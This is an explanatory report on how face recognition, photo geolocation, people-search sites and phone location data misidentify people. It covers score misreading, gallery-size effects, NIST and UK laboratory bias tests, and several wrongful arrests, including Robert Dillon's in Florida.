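# Harms from Confident Misidentification by AI Geolocation and People-Finding Tools

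## How AI tools link a person to a place

In August 2024 a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, on a charge of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Dillon says he had never visited the city, which is more than 300 miles from Fort Myers. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), a police face search had listed him as a possible match for a man on grainy surveillance footage. Prosecutors later dropped the charge.

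Dillon's arrest is an example of misidentification, a wrong link between a person and an image, a name, an event or a place. Witnesses and detectives made such mistakes long before computers, but artificial intelligence (AI) and large commercial databases have added new sources of error. Software can find a face in an image and attach a name to it, a database can attach an address to the name, and other tools attach a location to a photograph or coordinates to a phone. Each link is a separate inference with its own typical errors. The misidentified person sees only the outcome, which may be an arrest warrant, a guard at a shop door or a crowd of angry strangers online.

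### Names for faces

A police face search begins with a probe image, the picture of the unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software finds the face, turns its features into a numerical code called a template, and compares that code with the code of every face in the gallery, a database of known faces that might include a state's mugshots and driver's licence photographs. Engineers call this a one-to-many search. A border gate does a simpler one-to-one check, comparing a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport.

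Every comparison produces a similarity score, the algorithm's measure of how alike two face images are. A score of 93 out of 100 does not mean a 93% chance that the images show the same person, though people readily take it that way. The National Academies note that some uses of face search require matches to reach a minimum score, called the threshold. If the threshold is 80, a search whose best score is 74 reports no match.

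A detective usually gets back a candidate list, which ranks the highest-scoring faces for a person to examine. The list can include dozens or even hundreds of faces, according to the ACLU of Florida, the civil liberties group behind Dillon's suit. At most one of the people on it is the person in the probe image. If the police settle on a lookalike, the result is a false match, in which two different people are reported as the same person.

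According to the ACLU of Florida, FACES, the Florida system that produced Dillon's name, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, at least 196 law enforcement agencies could use it, and it handles over 8,000 searches a month. Its images include driver's licence photographs, so people without a criminal record can turn up in a search. About one US police department in ten uses face recognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The paper also presents the case for the technology, including its use by police in New Delhi to identify almost 3,000 missing children.

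Shops use a variant in which cameras scan everyone who walks in, so nobody has to choose a probe image. When a face resembles someone on a list, the system issues an automatic warning called a watchlist alert. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used these alerts between 2012 and 2020 to spot alleged shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists describes staff confronting customers, and searching an 11-year-old girl, because of incorrect matches.

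Members of the public can search for faces with PimEyes, a website that two programmers founded in Poland in 2017. *Face Recognition for the Masses* describes how the site compares the geometry of a face in an uploaded photograph with faces collected from across the web and returns any matches. In 2022, its chief executive put the collection at about 2.1 billion faces at most. The company says the service is for personal use only, but the investigative group Bellingcat found no measures to stop users from uploading pictures of other people. Journalists, including Bellingcat's own researchers, have used it, as have amateur sleuths. Michigan Public (2023) reported on TikTok videos, with many millions of views, in which people combined PimEyes with other search tools to name strangers, including a cameraman at a Taylor Swift concert. The face search supplied more pictures of the stranger, but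 finding a name took further steps, any of which could have gone wrong without making the video less entertaining.

### Places for photographs, names and phones

Image geolocation means inferring from a photograph's contents where it was taken. The output is a place name or a pair of coordinates. Vision-language models, which are AI models that take images and text and answer in text, now do much of this work. For example, a chatbot can take a holiday snapshot and reply with the name of a town. The pictures don't need embedded location data, as Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide* points out. Users range from investigative journalists to anyone with a chatbot account.

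Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of picture. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge et al., 2025) found that models did poorly on generic street views but reached 61% accuracy on images resembling social media posts. That is high enough to impress a user who tries a few personal photographs, but about four in ten answers are still wrong.

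Whether a wrong answer reaches the user depends partly on whether the question lets the model abstain, meaning answer "unknown" because the evidence is too weak. *GeoContext* (2026), a study of how vision-language models handle location hints, found that models declined to name a building in 43.6% of responses when the answer form allowed it. The share fell to 1.6% with a second form that required a city, an area and a building and had no "unknown" option. The researchers required an answer so they could measure the models' guesses, and their form also asked for a separate statement of confidence. A product that required a building but left out the confidence field would turn many abstentions into named buildings, without showing users how confident the model was.

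People-search sites take a name, sometimes with a town or an age to narrow the search, and return addresses, phone numbers and the names of relatives. They draw on data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal records such as names and address histories. Landlords, debt collectors, reporters and people with a private grudge all consult these records. The weak point is record linkage, the process of deciding whether records from different sources describe the same person. For example, a broker may have to decide whether the Maria Lopez on a 2015 lease is the same Maria Lopez who paid a court fine in 2022. If it wrongly merges the two, it sells a profile that gives one woman the other's address, and the profile may not show which records were combined.

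A phone estimates its position using satellite signals, Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons and cell towers. The owner sees the result as a blue dot on a map, inside a shaded circle. The circle's radius, called the error radius, is the distance from the dot within which the phone is expected to be, with a stated probability that people tend to forget. In Google's *Response to Rule 17 Subpoena* (2020), a product manager swore that the company aims for circles that contain about 68% of users. Even if the circles perform as intended, a radius of 100 metres therefore leaves roughly one user in three more than 100 metres from the dot.

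The circle drawn around a phone's estimated location does not always contain the phone as often as its stated confidence implies. If a 68% circle is well calibrated, it contains the phone 68 times in 100. Macarulla Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), whose study the Innocence Project (2026) cites in a brief to the US Supreme Court, found that without satellite positioning the circle contained the true location only 38% of the time on 3G networks and 33% on 2G.

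Police have used "geofence" requests to find out whose phones were near a place at a given time. In the case behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), officers investigating a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union asked Google for anonymised data on every phone within 150 metres, from half an hour before the crime to half an hour after it. They narrowed the list, obtained two hours of movements for the remaining phones, narrowed it again and received three people's names. Google estimated each phone's location as a circle and tested only whether the circle's centre fell inside the fence. One user in the Chatrie data had an error radius of 387 metres, more than twice the radius of the fence, and could have been in a hotel, a church or somebody's living room, as the Innocence Project notes. Google announced in 2023 that it would keep this location history on users'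 own devices, which removes the central database that such requests searched.

Chatbots can combine several of these steps in one reply. A member of the public can upload a photograph and ask a question in ordinary words, and the model may read a shop sign, infer a town, search the web and return a paragraph containing a name. A police candidate list shows other possible matches, and the circle around the blue dot on a phone map shows how uncertain the location is. A chatbot's reply includes neither alternatives nor a measure of uncertainty unless the developer builds them in or the user asks.

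### Wrong answers, over-read answers and dangerous ones

The simplest failure is a wrong answer, such as when a model places a photograph in the wrong city or a broker lists a house where the person never lived. Better data and algorithms can reduce these errors, and declining to answer can keep some of the remaining ones from reaching users.

In other cases the tool's output is accurate, but people infer too much from it. In December 2018 police in Avondale, Arizona, arrested Jorge Molina for murder because Google's records placed a device logged into his account near the shooting. The Innocence Project recounts that Molina was at a film with friends two miles away, and that a relative had been using an old phone of his that was still signed in. By that account the coordinates were correct, but police wrongly assumed that Molina was with the device. He spent six days in jail and lost his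 job and his car. In Gainesville, Florida, police made Zachary McCoy their lead suspect in a burglary after his location data showed him passing the house three times in an hour. The data correctly recorded his movements, but he was riding his bicycle in loops around the neighbourhood with an exercise app running.

Face search falls between these two failures. The software returns the most similar faces in its gallery, so if the culprit is not in the gallery, everyone it returns is innocent. In Dillon's case, the search returned a man who resembled the suspect, which is what engineers built it to do. According to the ACLU of Florida, the trouble grew when a sergeant passed the result on as "a 93% match on facial features" and the investigator treated that as close to proof. A vendor can fairly object that it never claimed its product could identify anyone, but that is a weak defence if the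 product displays a number that encourages users to treat a match as close to proof.

A tool can also cause harm when its answer is correct and the user understands it correctly. Someone who has fled a violent partner is in more danger if a tool gives their correct address than if it gives a wrong one. Privacy International lists covert surveillance and doxxing, the hostile publication of private details, among the risks of image geolocation. The remedy is refusal, which means declining a request because answering could cause harm, whether or not the tool could answer correctly. A chatbot that will not say where a stranger lives is refusing. This differs from abstaining, as when a chatbot says that it cannot make out a street sign. The danger from correct answers is a matter of privacy and safety, separate from misidentification, but it limits what accuracy can achieve, because any improvement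 that prevents wrong addresses also makes the tool more useful to stalkers.

### How errors multiply along a chain

Harm often comes at the end of several links joined together. Someone matches a face to a photograph online, takes a name from the page where the photograph appeared, and looks up an address for the name. Suppose that each link is right 90% of the time and that an error in one has no bearing on errors in the others. The chance that all three are right is

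0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73%. More than one such chain in four contains a mistake. With five links the figure drops to 59%. To bring a chain of three back up to 90%, each link would have to be right about 96.5% of the time.

The 90% is an illustration, and the accuracy of real links varies a good deal. If one of the three links were a photo location with the 61% accuracy that Grainge and colleagues measured on social-media-style images, and the other two stayed at 90%, the chain would be right slightly less than half the time.

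The 73% figure also assumes that errors at the three steps are independent, but even without that assumption the chain is right between 70% and 90% of the time. If errors tend to occur together, perhaps because one blurred picture spoils two steps, the chain is right more than 73% of the time. It can't exceed 90%, because every step must be right. If the errors never coincide, the three 10% failure rates add up and the chain is right 70% of the time. A user who sees only the last tool's "90%" is therefore seeing the best case for the whole chain.

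Later steps in the chain also don't reveal an earlier mistake. If a face search returns the wrong man's name, a people-search site may still return that man's correct address. A user who checks will find that the man exists and lives there.

Independence matters far more when investigators look for a second piece of evidence to test the first. Corroboration is evidence for an identification that does not derive from the match. Suppose a search names the wrong person in ten cases out of a hundred. An unrelated check that catches nine in ten wrong names would leave one innocent person under suspicion, while a check that mostly repeats the search would leave nearly all ten.

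In Dillon's case, police showed a restaurant manager six photographs, and the manager picked Dillon's. Dillon was in the array because the algorithm had found that he resembled the suspect, so the manager's choice was not independent of the face search. The ACLU of Florida argues that the other five photographs showed people chosen to resemble Dillon, which made him the most likely pick for anyone who remembered the suspect's face. The suspect had apparently ordered by phone or online. The restaurant's records of the account used for that order would have either corroborated the match or cleared Dillon, because they existed before anyone ran a face search. According to the complaint, the police never asked for them.

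## Why the best face match can be the wrong person

Robert Dillon came under suspicion because software put his face on a list of people who resembled a man on surveillance footage. The software makes these lists in a fixed series of steps, none of which checks whether the person being searched for is in the gallery of photos.

### From photograph to ranked list

The software starts by finding the face. It locates the eyes, then crops and turns the picture so that every face sits in roughly the same position. Errors at this stage carry through to the result. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the search software for the Police National Database, which forces across the country share. According to its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the software sometimes failed to find the eyes, and sometimes returned the wrong person because of a small extra face in the background.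 In 28 unusual cases, the testers used a feature that lets an operator mark the eyes by hand.

A neural network then converts the cropped face into its template, a list of numbers called a vector. Developers train the network on large sets of labelled photographs until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones.

Next comes the comparison. One common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If both vectors have length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of their matching entries:

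similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Real templates have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the probe's vector is (0.6, 0.8) and a gallery face has the vector (0.8, 0.6), their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A second gallery face with the vector (1, 0) scores 0.60. The first face ranks higher, and it would do so even if neither face belonged to the person in the probe image.

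The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software from companies around the world. Such software usually compares a photo with every face in a gallery in turn, but NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes two variations. Some developers adjust each similarity score based on the rest of the gallery. Others arrange the gallery in a graph so that the software can skip most of the comparisons.

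The operator's settings determine what happens to the sorted scores. Police systems have historically returned a fixed number of candidates, whatever their scores, for a person to review. An unattended system, such as one at an aircraft gate, applies a threshold instead.

Testers measure a search system by its hit rate and its false positive rate. The hit rate is the share of searches that return the right person when that person is in the gallery. The false positive rate is the share of searches that return anyone when the right person is not in the gallery. A system that always returns its top candidates has a false positive rate of 100%, and users can't tell from the list alone whether it includes the right person.

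Raising a threshold removes more false matches but also more true ones, because a poor photograph of the right person can score lower than a good photograph of a lookalike.

### Ten million chances to be wrong

Even with a strict threshold, most of the faces that a search returns can be wrong if the gallery is large. The numbers in the following example are illustrative. Suppose that a gallery contains 10 million faces, that there is a 50% chance the culprit is among them, and that the hit rate is 90%. The expected number of true matches per search is

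0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

Now suppose that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. A search makes 10 million comparisons, so it returns about 10 false matches. Over many searches, the share of returned faces that are right is

0.45 ÷ (10 + 0.45) ≈ 4%.

If the software makes only one false match per 100 million comparisons, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.1. The share of right answers rises to 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 82%, so nearly one returned face in five is still the wrong person. The result also depends on the chance that the culprit is in the gallery, which no software developer controls. If that chance is 10% instead of 50%, only 47% of the faces the better algorithm returns are the right person.

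The calculation assumes that every comparison is an independent chance of error. NIST warns that this assumption fits some algorithms poorly, particularly those that don't compare the probe with every face, and that their false positive rates may stay flat as the gallery grows. Identical twins can also cause false matches. They make up about 0.7% of people in the United States, according to a presentation by NIST's Patrick Grother. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers included one pair. The software never mistook either twin for the other, but their scores against each other fell within the range typical of two photographs of one person. If only one twin were in the gallery, a threshold could not reliably keep that twin off the list when the other was searched for.

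### Why a "93% match" is not a 93% chance

NIST states that similarity scores "cannot be understood as probabilities", so the 93 in Dillon's case did not mean a 93% chance that the match was correct. Each developer picks its own scale, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000, and the meaning of a given score can change between versions of the same product.

Rescaling the scores would not solve the problem, because the chance that a match is right depends on facts outside the two photographs, such as the size of the gallery. The weaker algorithm in the example makes one false match per million comparisons. If it searched 10,000 faces instead of 10 million, and the culprit still had a 50% chance of being in the gallery, it would return 0.01 false matches for every 0.45 true ones. About 98% of its matches above the threshold would then be right, compared with 4% in the larger gallery, even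 though the same two photographs could produce the same score in both.

High scores between strangers are also common in practice. The software on the Police National Database scores face matches from 0 to 1. When the National Physical Laboratory searched for people who were not in its gallery, 13.1% of searches returned somebody with a score above 0.75. A user who read such a score as a 75% chance that the match was correct would have been wrong every time, because the person they were looking for was not in the gallery.

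### What the accuracy tests measure

The newest NIST results for one-to-many search date from August 2026. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced that its algorithm had come first in most of the scenarios, including searches of 12 million mugshots. The company also reported cutting identification errors in the visa and border scenario by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but its announcement doesn't include any error rates.

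In 2023 Idemia's algorithm correctly matched 99.88% of faces in NIST's test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gave a miss rate of 0.15% for NEC, another vendor. For the August 2025 round, Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm's consistent performance in NIST tests* gave a miss rate of just below 0.001 percent for ROC, an American company, in a gallery of 1.6 million. NIST usually gives its rates as proportions, so the intended figure was probably just below 0.1%.

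These excellent results all come from searches for people who were in the gallery. An algorithm that finds 99.88% of them will still return the wrong person when the culprit is not in the gallery, unless the match score falls below a set threshold.

The test photographs are also better than most crime-scene images. They include mugshots, visa portraits and pictures from border posts, where the subject usually stands still in front of a camera. NIST acknowledges that its images don't include every kind of defect. It reports that leading algorithms increasingly tolerate poor pictures, but that blur and bad exposure still raise miss rates. A long gap between the two photographs also raises miss rates, because faces change. NIST runs separate tests on mugshots taken 12 or more years apart.

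Camera angle also matters. NIST (2021) removed unsuitable images from its frontal mugshot test, mostly profile views, faces in tattoos or on T-shirts, and photographs on the wall behind the subject. Removing them lowered the miss rate of every algorithm. The correction was reasonable for a test of frontal photographs, but a security camera above a shop door often captures the kind of side view that NIST removed.

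If blur lowers the culprit's score in a police search that always returns a list, the culprit drops down the ranking or off the list, and lookalikes take the top places. The detective sees a list of the usual length with an innocent person at the top, even though the culprit was in the gallery.

NIST says bad photographs can also make strangers look more or less alike to the software, depending on the algorithm, and that researchers have yet to characterise this effect fully. A vendor's results on good portraits are therefore weak evidence about its false match rate on security footage.

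### Why some groups face more false matches

NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences in face recognition found high error rates in one-to-one comparisons for Asians, African Americans, Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, as Axios' *Law enforcement's rising problem* (2019) reported.

NIST now publishes a separate comparison for one-to-many search. The gallery holds about 728,000 border photographs of some 350,000 adults, and algorithms search it with about 858,000 good-quality portraits from visa-style applications. NIST has no detailed records of ethnicity, so it uses region of birth instead and sorts people into eight groups: men and women from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery return a false match 2 times in 1,000, then applies the same threshold to everyone.

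The differences between demographic groups vary greatly by algorithm. With one algorithm, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women. Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the gallery contains over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which creates more chances of a false match. NIST therefore also estimates a false match rate per comparison. By that measure, the rate for West African women was about four times the rate for European women with one algorithm and about 60 times with another.

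NIST uses a made-up gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men to show how the makeup of a gallery and the accuracy of an algorithm combine. Suppose that the software confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never confuses a woman with a man. The expected number of false matches per search is then

for a woman: 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2

for a man: 80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.008.

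Women make up only a fifth of this gallery, but a search for a woman who isn't in it is 25 times as likely to produce a false match as the same search for a man.

NIST attributes these gaps in false matches to developers who did not train their algorithms on diverse faces or did not train them to equalise false positive rates across groups. Bad photography does not explain the gaps, because they appear in well-lit frontal portraits. Photography does affect misses, since a camera can underexpose skin that reflects less light or capture a tall person at an awkward angle. In NIST's tests, though, misses differ much less between demographic groups than false matches do.

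False matches also tend to occur between people from the same demographic group. They were perhaps 10 to 100 times less likely between people from different groups. An innocent person on a candidate list will therefore usually share the culprit's sex and ethnic background, which makes the error harder to spot.

### The UK police database test

In December 2025 the UK government published a test of the face search that police forces across the country were using. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that forces run about 25,000 searches a month against roughly 19 million custody photographs, using stills from CCTV, phones, doorbells and social media. The search algorithm was Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5.

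The National Physical Laboratory recruited 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. It photographed them in several ways, including selfies and pictures taken outdoors, then searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 real custody images, with roughly 30,000 from each of six groups: Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches, the gallery also held a custody image of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so any face returned above the threshold was a false match.

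With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the laboratory's results with a threshold, including false positive rates in the last five columns.

| Threshold | Hit rate | All | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
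| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for absent Black women returned a stranger about 100 times as often as searches for absent white women. That ratio is imprecise because the test included only 60 Black women and the rate for white women was close to zero, but the gap is far too large to be chance. The false positive rate also differed by age. It was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

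Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 widens the gap between Black and white women's false match rates by one measure and narrows it by another. The ratio rises from about 5 to about 100, while the difference falls from 57 percentage points to 10. The stricter setting reduces false matches for everyone, but those that remain fall more heavily on Black women. At 0.90 the test produces no false matches, but the hit rate was unequal, at 83% for Black men and 99% for Asian men.

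A search can wrongly name only people in the gallery, so they are the ones at risk. Which of them it wrongly names depends on whom the police search for as well as on the algorithm. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the probe images had the same mix of race and sex as national arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of the wrong people at the top of the lists but account for about 1% of arrests, while white men made up 29% and account for 69% of arrests. The test gallery held equal numbers from each group, which the real database presumably doesn't, so the actual shares will differ.

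The Home Office says the bias appears "in a limited set of circumstances". It has not disclosed the threshold police use, but says the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches at that setting. The hit rate in the laboratory's results reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are clear. The Home Office also says police treat the results as intelligence rather than evidence, and trained staff review every potential match.

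In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the journalists Wilding and Boffey cite documents they obtained showing that police chiefs learned of the technology's bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold for matches. The share of searches that produced potential matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month.

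That fall is hard to reconcile with the test. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the hit rate on the volunteers' photographs by only seven percentage points. If real searches behaved the same way, most of the leads that vanished must have been false. Alternatively, true matches may score much lower on CCTV stills than on the volunteers' photographs, in which case the laboratory's hit rates don't apply to police work. The published figures don't show how much of the fall each explanation accounts for.

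The real gallery is about 100 times larger than the laboratory's, which adds to the uncertainty. If false matches grew in proportion, a search at a threshold of 0.80 for someone not in the gallery would return nearly three strangers on average, and about 94% of such searches would return at least one. Police recorded matches in 56% of searches, including true matches. This lower figure suggests that simple scaling overstates the problem, that police images score lower, or that the threshold was different.

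The Home Office received the initial findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026). The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection in the UK, did not learn of the bias until late November 2025. It called the delay "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

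### Do newer algorithms close the gap?

Defenders of face recognition reply that the police database was running old software. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and had reached version 5.9 by the time the test came out, and NIST had recorded improvements in the meantime. NIST agrees that some developers have reduced demographic differences since 2019.

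The best evidence for this reply comes from the algorithm the Home Office chose as a replacement. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) describes the same test of this algorithm, with the same volunteers. No stranger scored above 3,051 and no true match scored below 3,981. Any threshold between those two scores, such as 3,500, gave a 100% hit rate and no false matches for any group.

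Even at a badly chosen threshold, the differences were smaller. When the threshold was loose enough to produce false matches in 5% of searches for people who were not in the database, the rate was about three times as high for Black women (9.1%) as for white women (3.2%), but the differences by ethnicity were not statistically significant. The reply is right that large demographic gaps in face recognition are avoidable.

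The claim is much less secure when applied to police searches. Every volunteer's photograph was in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Blurred footage would lower the scores of true matches, and a gallery 100 times larger would contain closer lookalikes, so the gap between 3,051 and 3,981 could narrow or close. The number of volunteers also limits what a perfect result can prove. If each of the 60 Black women counts as one trial, finding no false matches is compatible with an actual false match rate of up to about 5%. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that officials will also use other evidence when they choose the settings, and will monitor the system in use.

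A good algorithm also protects people only after the police install it. When the government published the results, the Cognitec software was still in service, and operational tests of its replacement were due to begin in early 2026. A vendor's ranking for its latest product doesn't show how well a version that a police force bought years earlier performs. NIST advises buyers to learn how their own algorithm behaves and to set the threshold for whichever group has the highest false positive rate.

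The equal results depend on the threshold. Many police searches use none, so that investigators always have candidates to examine. Idemia's algorithm made no errors at a threshold of 3,500, but when the laboratory lowered the threshold to 1,000, the algorithm returned a stranger in every search for a person who was not in the gallery.

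## How false face matches led to arrests

A wrong name on a candidate list does harm only when somebody acts on it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after a face search falsely matched him to the suspect and a photo lineup seemed to confirm the match. They held him for about 30 hours. When national media reported the arrest that June, it became the first widely known case of its kind in the United States. The city later agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024).

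Later cases make it hard to believe that the arrest was an unfortunate but isolated mistake. The ACLU of Georgia attributes that description to supporters of police face searches.

### Robert Dillon

The most detailed account of any of these arrests is Robert Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers filed in July against the city of Jacksonville Beach, its investigator, the sheriff of Jacksonville and one of the sheriff's sergeants. These are allegations, and the lawyers make some of them only "upon information and belief", the legal phrase for claims a plaintiff thinks are true but can't yet prove.

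Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, police answered a call from a McDonald's where a man had repeatedly asked a girl under twelve whether she wanted to leave with him. The next morning an officer went to see the security footage and took two pictures with his phone, apparently of the computer screen. Dillon's lawyers believe these pictures became the probe images. The man's face was partly turned away and partly in shadow, and photographing a screen adds glare and distorts colours. The police had the footage, so they could have searched with a frame taken directly from it.

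The investigator took over the case a week later. The restaurant's manager told him the man was a regular customer she had seen several times. Older footage might therefore have included a better picture of the man, but Dillon alleges that the investigator never looked for one. The investigator searched booking photographs and the county's sex offender registry without finding a suspect, then sent the pictures to neighbouring forces.

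On 15 December a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that a face search had produced the "93% match" to Dillon. By Dillon's account, the sergeant didn't warn that the result was only a lead or give the number of other candidates or their scores, so the investigator could not tell whether the next candidate had scored 92 or 60.

It is also unclear which system produced the score. In the original *Complaint*, filed in June 2026, Dillon's lawyers said it was FACES, the Florida database, and also sued the sheriff of Pinellas County, who runs it. The July version drops that sheriff from the suit and no longer names the system.

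The investigator phoned Dillon the same afternoon and, as Dillon recalls, said he was convinced Dillon was the man in the video. Dillon answered that he lived in Fort Myers, had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. He agreed to let local police visit him. He then called the Fort Myers police and the Jacksonville Beach police to ask about the call, and an employee at each told him it sounded like a hoax or a scam. He heard nothing more for eight months.

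In January 2024 the manager picked Dillon's photograph from the array. The investigator also requested licence plate reader records for Dillon's two vehicles for the day of the incident and the days either side of it. The readers had not recorded either vehicle in Duval County, which includes Jacksonville Beach. The case record then has no entries from 19 January until 31 July, when the investigator applied for an arrest warrant. A judge signed it the next day.

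The application gave the judge the 93% figure and the manager's choice. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, it left out the plate search, Dillon's denial, his scar, the distance to Fort Myers and the manager's remark that the man was a regular. It also left out the police department's rule that face search results are "strictly investigative leads".

A deputy arrested Dillon at home, in front of his wife, on 26 August, and he spent the night in custody. He borrowed $1,500 and pledged the title to his truck to get out, then paid a defence lawyer several thousand dollars. He could not work for about a month, lost income during stone crab season and fell behind on his rent. Prosecutors dropped the charge on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest. His lawyers put it at 69 days, which doesn't match their own dates. Clearing the arrest from his record took nearly a year. The county removed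 his mugshot from its website only after a television reporter intervened, and copies stayed up elsewhere.

The Jacksonville Beach police have said only that they submit all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office, which alone decides whether to proceed. If the allegations are true, that is a weak answer, because prosecutors and judges can weigh only the facts the investigator gives them. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if an officer offered a face match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, "I would probably kick you out of my office". But his own sergeant allegedly sent the match without cautioning that it was not probable cause.

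The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office called it wrong to find probable cause solely because a person's photo appeared in a face search. The investigator had a little more evidence, since the manager had also picked Dillon. Under the Jacksonville Beach rule, officers must make the agency's "own identity determination" and not act solely on search results, but Dillon's lawyers point out that the rule doesn't explain what counts as such a determination. An officer could read it and sincerely believe that a lineup was enough. The lawyers allege that the department has since neither revised the rule nor retrained its officers.

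### Jalil Richardson and "Nick"

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office made a similar mistake with Jalil Richardson, who lives in Charlotte, North Carolina. According to Dillon's lawyers, a face search wrongly linked Richardson to a car theft, and a photo array followed. The authorities then extradited him to Florida. Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026) reports that he spent more than 50 days in jail, while Dillon's lawyers say nearly three months. The figures may differ because only one includes his time in custody before the extradition.

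Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. The news site Common Dreams reported that Richardson had given them time sheets showing he was at work in North Carolina when the thief took the car. He complained that nobody had contacted him or checked whether he had been in Florida. The sheriff's office replied that face recognition is "just one tool in a large toolbox for investigators". Investigators could also have used his employer's records, which existed before the arrest.

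A third Jacksonville case became public in September 2026. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reported that deputies had arrested a 38-year-old man, identified only as "Nick", after a child sex crime sting. He was charged with soliciting a child online and unlawfully using a two-way communication device, but had committed neither crime. The case cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but at least one police report remained afterward.

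Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops*, traced the arrest to a lead officer who had trusted the software instead of investigating fully. Prosecutors left her off their Brady List, a roster of officers whose credibility as witnesses is in doubt, because she had not been dishonest. Their spokesman, David Chapman, said officers generally go on the list for dishonesty or being arrested, not for mistakes. That distinction is reasonable, but it means a defence lawyer in the officer's next face recognition case would not learn about this case from the list.

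### What police could have checked

The simplest check was to find out where the suspect had been on the day of the crime. It would have cleared both Richardson and Nijeer Parks. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Parks in 2019 because of a false match, and he spent ten days in jail. According to Dillon's lawyers, Parks had been miles from the scene and had an alibi that police could have verified.

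Before the photo array, the investigator in Dillon's case already knew that the manager had described a regular customer and that Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. A commercial crabber who goes out six days a week on the other side of the state is very unlikely to be a regular at that restaurant. Comparing the two facts was the easiest check available, and police could have done it without asking anything new. The restaurant's order records might have been more useful, since they could have led police to the customer the manager described.

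The scar and the plate search were weaker evidence. A scar may not show up in a dark, blurred picture. A plate reader can miss a car, and a suspect can travel in somebody else's. Even so, the plate search should have lowered the investigator's confidence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that he had thought it 50% likely that Dillon was the man, and that the readers would have caught Dillon's car 70% of the time if he had made the trip. Out of 100 suspects like this, 50 are guilty, and the readers miss 15 of them. The other 50 are innocent and stayed at home, so the readers record none of them. That leaves 65 suspects with no record, of whom

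15 ÷ 65 ≈ 23%

are guilty. Under these assumptions the search cuts the probability of guilt by more than half. The investigator had asked for this test himself, and by Dillon's account the judge never heard how it came out.

In the case of "Nick", the natural check was to trace the account or device used to send the messages. A charge of soliciting a child online depends on such messages, and tracing either one is a way to identify the sender without relying on a face match.

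In Dillon's case, more than seven months passed between the face search and the warrant, and for most of that time, according to the *First Amended Complaint*, nobody worked on the case. Urgency therefore can't explain the arrest, as it sometimes can when police have to act on thin evidence because a suspect is dangerous or about to flee.

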